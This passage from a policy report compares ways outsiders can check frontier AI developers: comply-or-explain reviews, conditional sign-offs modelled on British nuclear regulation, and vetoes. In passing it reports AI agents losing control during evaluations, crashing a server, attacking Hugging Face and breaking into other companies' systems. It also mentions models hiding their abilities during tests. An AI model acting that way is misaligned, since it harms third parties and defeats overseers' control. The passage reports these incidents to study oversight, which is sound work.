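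The May reviews also show how quickly a finding can go out of date. They applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's control over what outside reviewers publish has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and they kept all their conclusions. A right to veto publication is hard to reconcile with comply or explain, because a developer could avoid answering a recommendation by preventing anyone from reading it. The policy itself has better terms, under which reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including concerns about how Anthropic handled the review. METR's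 newer embedded team can also publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

### A disagreement over a threshold

The clearest disagreement so far came in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

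Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. On the same day, 5 November, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have been sure.

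Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a public post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report on how Anthropic was doing against its own policy.

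This was a real explanation, in which McCandlish admitted a downside and gave a specific reason. But it dealt with the redactions and did not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold. McCandlish was also not required to write it.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The filing does not show that Anthropic accepted METR's finding, because the company had already warned in an earlier version that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and a judgment about future models is not an admission about those of July. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic also says it does not think this model has met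 the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain.

The filing exposes a gap in the rule on compulsory reviews, which applies when Anthropic concludes that a model covered by a Risk Report has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, a literal reading would not require a review. Anthropic could reasonably read the rule more broadly, since it intended the threshold to define the models that need a review. It will have to choose a reading for its next Risk Report, due by February 2027.

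### Checking whether Anthropic followed its procedures

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate outside review of whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer might check that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the right people. The review is designed to check only procedure, so Anthropic could pass it in a year when it badly misjudged a model. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results or respond to them.

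Procedural failures are easier to explain and judge than mistakes about risk. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it considered the risk from every lapse minimal.

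An outsider can follow an explanation like that fairly easily, but Anthropic conceded that its first policy had defined the interval ambiguously, so even a three-day delay was open to some dispute. Anthropic also judged its own conduct. Its new policy clarified the definition and extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That change may well have been sensible, but a company that writes its own code can always respond to a breach by loosening the requirements.

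### Legal duties to give reasons

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit requirement does not by itself create a duty to give reasons. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, a regulator may be able to act on that finding whatever the developer replies. But if the auditor recommends a test the developer never promised, the developer can ignore the recommendation unless the law separately requires an answer. Such audits could be very useful for catching broken promises while adding little pressure on developers whose promises were too weak.

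The European Union's code of practice includes a duty to explain, but it concerns whether a developer uses outside evaluators at all. A developer that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. The second applies if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

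A developer that relies on either exception has to justify this in its report to the Commission's AI Office. This fits Cadbury's method well because the rule is specific and the AI Office knows the subject and has powers of its own. If a developer claims that nobody suitable was available, the Office is likely to ask whom it approached.

The duty is weaker once an evaluator has delivered its findings. The developer must include any available outside reports and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It would find it awkward to omit an evaluator's serious objection from that explanation, but the code does not require a reply to each recommendation. The explanation is mainly for the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's blueprint, with its published response to CAISI, comes closer to a full comply-or-explain review.

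### Whether explanations become boilerplate

The British evidence supports the most common objection to comply or explain, that companies learn to write uninformative explanations. For example, if a reviewer recommended repeating a deception test on the final version of a model, the developer could answer that it "takes safety seriously and considers its existing evaluations sufficient". It could reuse that sentence for every recommendation and every model.

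Defenders can reply that the explanation doesn't need to be good, as long as refusing harms the developer. In the earlier invented example, a public cost of just over 6 was enough to make the developer choose the safer model. If repeating a test would take two days and refusing would bring a week of hostile questions from journalists and customers, the developer will probably repeat the test, and nobody will have to read an explanation. If this were true, we would expect compliance to rise even with poor explanations, as it has in Britain.

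Requiring developers to explain a refusal does little if everyone comes to accept boilerplate. Developers can then refuse recommendations without consequence, and even one that is easy to follow can fail. For the requirement to work, a bad explanation has to embarrass the developer more than a good one would.

Britain's later corporate governance code tried to do this by describing what a good explanation contains. A company that departs from the code should set out the background, give a clear rationale and describe what it is doing about any additional risk. If the departure is temporary, it should say when it expects to comply. Under the same standard, a developer that refused to repeat the deception test would have to give an explanation it could not easily reuse for the next model: what had changed since the early version, why its other tests would catch the same behaviour, and whether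 it planned to run the test after release.

The accident investigators' practice of grading replies would help even more. METR could mark each of Anthropic's answers as adequate or inadequate, so journalists and regulators would not have to work through the technical argument. Grading would also help when Anthropic needs to keep some of its reasons secret. Anthropic could give METR its full reasons in private and publish a shorter version, and METR could confirm whether the full reasons supported the decision. METR's reviewers already do something similar when they assess redactions.

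The reply would also have to come before a release to influence it. Ninety days is a tolerable wait for a rule on cargo holds, but a developer could release a model and begin training its successor in that time.

Requiring better explanations would do less to make a developer follow a very expensive recommendation, such as withholding its best model for six months. The developer could explain its disagreement honestly and in detail, accept a bad grade from the reviewer and release the model the same day.

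## Conditional sign-off

Under a conditional sign-off, a developer has to wait for a reviewer's approval before releasing its model, whereas it can reject a recommendation and release the model anyway, however poor its explanation. But conditions limit the reviewer's power. A trigger determines when the developer needs approval at all, and might cover only models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Approval criteria determine when the reviewer must approve, such as once the developer's filters block 99% of dangerous requests. An arrangement can have a trigger, approval criteria, or both.

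### How conditions can empty a sign-off

A trigger achieves little if the developer can avoid it. When the tests are ambiguous, staff who want to release a model can sincerely conclude that it falls just short of the threshold. A developer could also divide one large upgrade into five small ones, none of which crosses the threshold, or describe a release to 100,000 customers as a test.

Criteria for approval can fail even when everyone applies them honestly. Suppose the criteria require filters that block 99% of dangerous requests. If a model receives a million such requests a month, 10,000 will get through, but the reviewer still has to approve the model. The reviewer also has to approve a model that meets the criteria after discovering a danger they don't mention. Vaguer criteria, such as "adequate safeguards", avoid these problems but let the reviewer refuse almost anything.

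A deadline can turn a sign-off requirement into an ordinary waiting period. If the reviewer's silence counts as approval after 30 days, the developer can go ahead whenever the reviewer is late.

These weaknesses compound each other. In a hypothetical case, developers judge which models cross the threshold for review, and they send the reviewer 60% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer finishes 70% of those reviews before the deadline and refuses 80% of the dangerous models it finishes reviewing. The sign-off then stops about 34% of the dangerous models. Perfect judgment by the reviewer would raise this to only 42%, while a trigger that caught every dangerous model would raise it to 56%. Control over the trigger may therefore matter more than the reviewer's skill.

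### Graded permissions in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses conditional sign-offs. A company needs a site licence to build or operate a nuclear plant, and it commits an offence if it breaches any of the licence's 36 standard conditions. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, explains the powers these conditions give ONR.

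ONR exercises these powers through formal documents called licence instruments. The table describes four of them, using the wording in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Two of the examples come from ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) and *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021).

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
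| Consent | Lets the company take a step that ONR has said it may not take alone | Moving from one stage of construction to the next |
| Approval | Fixes a document or procedure, which the company then can't change without further approval | The terms of reference of the company's nuclear safety committee |
| Agreement | Lets the company depart from a fixed limit | Extending a reactor's operating period from May 2021 to May 2022 |
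| Notification | Tells the company to submit its safety case and wait for consent before operating | Starting up a new plant after commissioning |

Notification here goes from the regulator to the company, the opposite of a developer's duty to notify an outsider. ONR can also issue a specification, which names the steps that need consent, or a direction, which can order the company to halt construction or shut down a plant.

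ONR has to give its consent in writing, so if it says nothing, the work stays stopped. It can also withdraw consent later.

ONR also controls when its sign-off is required, because it decides which steps to specify. But it relies on companies to sort their proposed changes by safety significance, and it generally concentrates on the most significant. Its guide warns inspectors that a company might put a change in too low a category, or divide a project into several minor proposals that add up to a serious one. ONR therefore advises that companies' procedures should let it intervene in lower categories too. An outside reviewer of AI models would need a similar right to examine models that the developer had placed below the threshold.

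Many of ONR's permissions have no basis in statute. Companies commit in their own procedures to stop at certain points until ONR is satisfied, and ONR may respond by email or in meeting minutes. In minor cases, it can acknowledge a proposal or accept it for information, and the company may then proceed "by implication". These commitments are much like an AI developer's voluntary promises, except that ONR can use its statutory powers if a nuclear company breaks one, so the company gains little by doing so.

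### From request to release at Hinkley Point C

A hold point is a stage in a project that the company may not pass until ONR releases it. One hold point concerned the reactor pressure vessel for the first of two reactors at Hinkley Point C, a power station that NNB GenCo is building in Somerset. The vessel, a steel container about 13 metres long and weighing almost 500 tonnes, will hold the reactor's fuel. Engineers can't show that the consequences of its failure would be tolerable, so they have to show that it won't fail.

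Lifting the vessel into place posed little direct nuclear danger, and ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) says the risks of the lift alone probably wouldn't have justified a formal instrument. But there had been quality problems at the French factory that made the vessel, and irregularities in the records of a Japanese company that produced forgings for nuclear use. ONR also wanted to explain publicly why it trusted such an important component.

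In July 2023 ONR specified that NNB GenCo would need ONR's consent before moving the vessel out of storage on the site. The company had already drafted a list of what it had to achieve before the move, and revised it after consulting its nuclear safety committee. A company panel examined the evidence for each of the 26 items in July and August 2024. NNB GenCo's internal regulator, a team that checks the company's work, then required three more actions. On 25 September the safety committee discussed the move for 90 minutes, and every member supported it. ONR sent observers to the August panel and the committee meeting.

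NNB GenCo applied for consent in October with 12 actions still open. ONR's inspectors recommended consent, but ONR planned to hold it until about a week before the vessel's move while the company reported its progress on the open actions. ONR gave consent in November, and the company finished installing the vessel on 3 December, according to The Construction Index's *First reactor goes in at Hinkley Point C*.

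NNB GenCo had listed 20 unresolved points when the vessel left the factory, and six were still open. ONR accepted this because the remaining work didn't affect the installation and would be complete before a later round of tests. A reviewer of an AI model could make the same distinction, for example by allowing internal use while a test that mattered only for public release was still running.

The formal decision took only weeks because ONR had been assessing the vessel since before it left France. SecureBio, by contrast, had four days to evaluate Astra. ONR normally tells companies to allow about three months for a permission, and it charges licence applicants for the cost of assessing them. Such fees could help a body like CAISI pay for more reviews, although ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) says the regulator has finite resources and may have to schedule applications around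 other work.

A single successful application shows how much a company will do before asking ONR for permission, but not how readily ONR refuses. *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (ONR, 2024) also describes months of work by the regulator's own specialists.

ONR applied a lighter process to the second reactor's vessel because the first installation had given it confidence in the company's arrangements. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) reports that a single readiness inspection, which found no shortfalls, was enough. This is a sensible way to save time on routine cases, but it would be riskier for AI. The second installation largely repeated the first, whereas a new model may do things that none of its predecessors could.

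The choice of hold points may be more useful to AI developers. ONR sometimes requires permission before there is any nuclear danger, because construction mistakes can become too expensive to correct. Otherwise, a company might pour the concrete and then argue that a safer design was no longer practical. Developers face a similar temptation after spending heavily on a training run. A sign-off before training could prevent such arguments, which a sign-off before release would come too late to settle.

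### Anthropic's Board and Trust

A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust only if "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. Requiring this extra approval makes sense because a company can nearly always point to a reckless competitor.

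However, the policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide, since that officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". But the officer is also one of the two people who could approve the report alone if the answer were no.

The wording of the report could determine whether the Board and the Trust must approve it. If a new model posed a worrying risk of sabotage and two rivals had released similar models, Anthropic could sincerely write that the risk is high but that holding back would achieve little. The report would then go to the Board and the Trust for approval. Anthropic could also sincerely write that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable and mention the rivals in a later paragraph. In that case, the directors and trustees would receive the report only after its approval.

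Williams and Freund, summarising version 3.0 of the policy, say approval is necessary when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk. Version 3.4 requires approval only when a comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in the decision. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such a comparison, it must discuss the comparison in the report. Anthropic could therefore rely partly on rivals' behaviour without the Trust having a vote.

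Anthropic faces some checks on interpreting the policy to suit itself. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models pose the same risks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could complain, anonymously if they wish, that it should have gone to the Trust. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to go to at least one director. The trustees could also object when they received the report, though the policy doesn't say who would settle the dispute.

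Anthropic already has a better rule for redactions, under which the Trust can declare a report "significantly redacted" on its own judgment. If the Trust could also decide whether a comparison with rivals had played a major role, the trustees could determine for themselves when their power applies.

When sign-off is required, the Trust has something close to a narrow veto over the report. The Board and the Trust must both give "explicit approval", so neither can consent by staying silent, and the policy sets no deadline or criteria for their decision.

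But Risk Reports are separate from model releases. A model released the week after one report may not appear in another for months, and the policy doesn't require the Trust to approve the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes for a significantly more capable model. It also doesn't specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw models already in use if the Trust rejected a report that covered them. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler commitment, that the Board should sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. This would tie approval directly to deployment, although Anthropic would still judge the model's capabilities.

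### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve releases by either company, giving each some say over the other's. In 2023 OpenAI said the board's role was to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability threshold, such as GPT-4. Microsoft was outside OpenAI's management, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to put OpenAI's models into products quickly.

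The best-known test of the arrangement came in late 2022, when Microsoft tried out a new version of its Bing search engine in India, as Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that some employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of the tests.

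Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Microsoft's admission supports Kokotajlo's account of the missing review, but the claim that the board then failed to act rests mainly on Kokotajlo, who was describing what he had heard.

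Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach when an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

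The public record doesn't show whether a small trial counted as a deployment under the board's rules. If it didn't, the trigger for review was too narrow, because real customers were using the model. If it did, Microsoft went ahead without permission and apparently suffered no penalty. Either way, the board could not protect the public from a release nobody submitted to it. Each company needed someone responsible for reporting every external trial, and the board needed its own way to check.

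### An expert panel on artificial general intelligence

For commercial reasons, Microsoft and OpenAI later agreed to let outsiders rule on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under their earlier contract, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Microsoft therefore risked losing access to OpenAI's most valuable technology if the board decided that it was AGI.

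In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, how the companies would choose its members or what evidence it would require.

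The panel could have constrained OpenAI, because Microsoft had money at stake and could have enforced the contract in court. But the panel would have ruled only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so OpenAI could have avoided a ruling by not declaring it.

An outside check on claims that OpenAI had reached AGI made sense for its contract with Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain financially from declaring AGI too early. The same design would be wrong for safety, because a safety framework usually gives the developer the opposite incentive, since crossing a threshold brings extra work and delay. An outside safety panel would need to check claims that a model had *not* crossed a threshold, such as Anthropic's judgment about the July models that METR disputed.

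The arrangement lasted about six months in its original form. In April 2026 the companies amended their agreement to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and to continue OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. These changes removed the main reasons for asking a panel about AGI. If the panel still has anything to decide, it is probably the date when Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's research methods. The arrangement offers a contractual model, but no published ruling by the panel is known, so there is no evidence from it of how outsiders would rule on a disputed threshold.

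### Private certificates in California

SB 813, a bill that California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a system of private certificates for AI models. The attorney general would designate private organisations, which would certify models that met their safety requirements. These organisations would have the final say over their certificates, but certification would be voluntary, so a developer that failed to get a certificate, or never applied for one, could still release its model.

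A voluntary certificate affects a release only if it is worth more to the developer than meeting its conditions costs. As introduced, the bill offered certified developers protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection might not have been enough in the earlier invented example. The developer gets 40 by releasing its model without the fix. If a verifier required the fix, which costs 60, and the certificate removed all of the developer's remaining losses, the developer would also get 40. Protection from lawsuits alone would leave it with less than 40, because some of those losses come from lost customers.

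A lenient verifier that gave the same protection without requiring the fix would be much more attractive, because the developer would get 100. Verifiers competing for clients would have a strong incentive to lower their standards, and society would still face the original 30% chance of harm. The state could counter this by checking verifiers' work and removing careless ones, but it would need much of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector.

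Customers and insurers could give a certificate more force. If hospitals refused to buy uncertified models, a developer might treat certification as necessary even if the law didn't require it. A government could also require certification for its own purchases, much as OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that lack a recognised evaluation. Such a rule would turn a voluntary certificate into a conditional sign-off for sales to that government, but the developer would remain free to sell uncertified models to other buyers.

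### Who is responsible after approval?

A sign-off can make a developer less careful. Its engineers may look less hard for problems if they expect the reviewer to find them, and after an accident its lawyers can point to the approval. The reviewer then takes much of the blame for a product it didn't build and saw only briefly. If sign-off also protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer has even less reason to keep looking for problems after the release.

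British nuclear regulation is designed to keep responsibility with the company. Under ONR's guide, a company should finish its own review, including by its highest safety committee, before it formally asks for permission. ONR generally avoids commenting on drafts, partly so that a company doesn't mistake early discussions for acceptance. Its inspectors examine a sample of the evidence, so their consent doesn't mean they have checked everything. After ONR grants a licence, the company remains responsible for meeting its legal requirements.

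The safety committee can only advise the company, but if the company intends to reject any of that advice, the company must tell ONR and give reasons. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for its internal safety group, so that an outside reviewer would learn of a disagreement before deciding whether to approve a model.

These rules reduce the problem but can't remove it. A company that knows which documents inspectors usually sample may take more care over those than over the rest. But the alternative is often a developer that answers to nobody before a release, which seems unlikely to make its engineers more careful.

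Stated conditions also protect the developer from arbitrary refusal. In 2022, ONR could not license another planned power station, Sizewell C, because of unresolved issues with the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land at the site. Current±'s *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C* reports that ONR granted the licence after the company had resolved both. The company still needed separate permission to begin nuclear construction.

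Under its licensing guidance, ONR tells applicants about any shortfalls in their applications and gives them a chance to fix these. If the shortfalls remain, the chief inspector refuses the application in writing and gives reasons. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review the process, go to court or submit a better application.

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use considerable judgment in deciding whether the company has reduced risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", so approval isn't automatic. For particularly contentious permissions, ONR can ask other senior inspectors for their written views before it decides, and they must not confer until all of them have replied. The company gets a reasoned decision from several people, but it can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy them.

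A reviewer of AI models could follow the same procedure, but its criteria might be much harder to meet. Sizewell C's owners could settle a question about land with lawyers and money. A developer asked to prove that its model wasn't hiding its abilities during tests might have no accepted way to do so, and the condition would then block the release just as a veto would.

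## Binding veto

The holder of a binding veto can use its own judgment to stop a decision, even if the developer has done everything asked of it. Few real powers are this absolute, because courts can review most of them and laws often limit the grounds for using them.

### Four kinds of veto

Suppose developers release 40 models a year and a regulator has the staff to examine 10. If every release needs the regulator's approval, 30 models have to wait. If the regulator can only block particular releases, those 30 are released unexamined. A regulator that can withdraw models after release could concentrate on the 10 that cause the most trouble, but only after the trouble has started. A court could order a halt at any stage, but only if someone sues, and the judge has to apply the law even if she thinks the model is too dangerous.

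| Kind of veto | What happens if the holder does nothing | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every release | The model stays unreleased | China's registration of generative AI services |
| Power to block a particular release | The release goes ahead | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Power to withdraw a released model | The model stays on sale | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act |
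| Court order | The conduct continues until a judge rules | The injunction California wants against OpenAI |

A veto can stop an action but can't compel a better one. If a regulator blocks a model because its safeguards are weak, the developer may strengthen them or shelve the model. The regulator can offer approval in exchange for improvements, but this works only if the developer still wants to release the model.

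Blocking a new model can leave the public worse off than approving it would. Suppose a model already on sale is expected to cause 50 units of harm a month, and its successor would cause 20 because it has better safeguards. A regulator that looks only at the successor might decide that 20 is too much and block the model. Customers would then keep using the older one, and the harm would stay at 50.

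A veto over release also doesn't restrict training or internal use unless its terms cover them, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A developer that can't sell its new model might use it more internally, since the computing power set aside for customers would be available.

### Registration in China

China comes closest to requiring approval before every release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. On paper, registration is only a filing, and the older rules on recommendation algorithms that govern it let companies file up to ten working days after launch.

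In practice, companies wait for the regulator's approval. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. It publishes lists of the services it has accepted but not of those it has rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses.

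A 2024 technical standard gives companies some idea of what they must show. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Many of the risks the standard lists are political, such as inciting people to subvert state power, and a model could pass while being very good at hacking.

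China has the most heavily used veto over AI releases, but it was designed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to block a particular release. In October 2025, OpenAI's operating business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, but agreed not to after OpenAI made commitments, several of which concern the committee.

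Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release". It can do this even if the model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own published framework, so this power is a veto rather than a conditional sign-off. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

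The committee can also act on a wide range of harms. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), its chair, Zico Kolter, said its concerns cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

In these decisions, the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. This rules out the most obvious bad reason for approving a dangerous model, but it still leaves members much discretion, since someone who cares only about humanity could think a quick release would benefit it.

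It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment". It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that grants the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On a natural reading, this includes training. But the only halt the memorandum explicitly mentions is a halt to release, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

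A court can enforce these commitments. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If the company released a model that the committee had halted, California could sue. But the attorney general would have nothing to enforce if the committee never used its power.

#### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that criticised the reorganisation. Kolter testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said the company had not pushed back.

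This was sworn testimony, and no other internal body in this report is publicly known to have imposed as much on a frontier developer. But the coalition notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of resistance might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for short delays that the company could easily accept. A disagreement over a flagship model would be a much better test.

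A body with this much authority can still miss a decision, as may have happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. If nobody had, its members would not have known to use their right to stop dangerous work.

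The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping it oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit, at no charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. The committee could therefore ask for its own investigators, who could read incident reports every day instead of waiting for management to raise problems at meetings.

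Most of the members also have divided roles. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A member who halted a release could therefore also have to consider the lost revenue as a company director. The memorandum requires that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI had not named one by September. Its two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

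### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict the availability of a model already on sale, withdraw it or recall it.

This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a developer that doesn't comply faces a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. If the developer expected to earn more than that from the model in Europe, it might be tempted to pay the fine rather than comply, although the regulator would then be determined to find further breaches.

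The legal test is loose. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the Union as a whole. Read literally, the article doesn't attach this condition to a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well still expect strong evidence for these harsher measures.

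Developers also have some procedural protection. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, they have the rights that EU product safety law gives to manufacturers. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent. The Commission's AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The threat of a recall can then lead the developer to make the model safer, which a veto alone can't guarantee.

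So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

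On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is not known to have ordered one. On 2 December, Mätzler was still analysing the AI Office's initial questions to providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

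An order from the Commission would also apply only to the European market. OpenAI could withdraw a model from Europe and still sell it in the United States and use it in its San Francisco offices.

### California's request for an injunction

On 16 November 2026, California asked a court to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts protections into the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. The lawsuit therefore concerns development before release, which a veto over release would not cover.

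California relies on two general laws because neither it nor the federal government has a law against training a dangerous model. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which are activities that harm a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This is close to the comparison of society's gains and losses in the invented example, except that here a judge would make it.

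Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a press conference that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop violating the law, ensure that it tests and develops its models safely, and pay for its violations. Such an order can go further than an ordinary veto, because a judge can require a company to do something as well as forbid it. But "safely" is too vague to enforce in a court order. The judge would need expert help to turn it into specific duties, such as keeping test systems off the internet or having staff watch them at night.

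The injunction probably matters more than the fines. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be about $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

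OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. OpenAI is right that the problem is wider, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other companies' systems during tests. But that does little to answer the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

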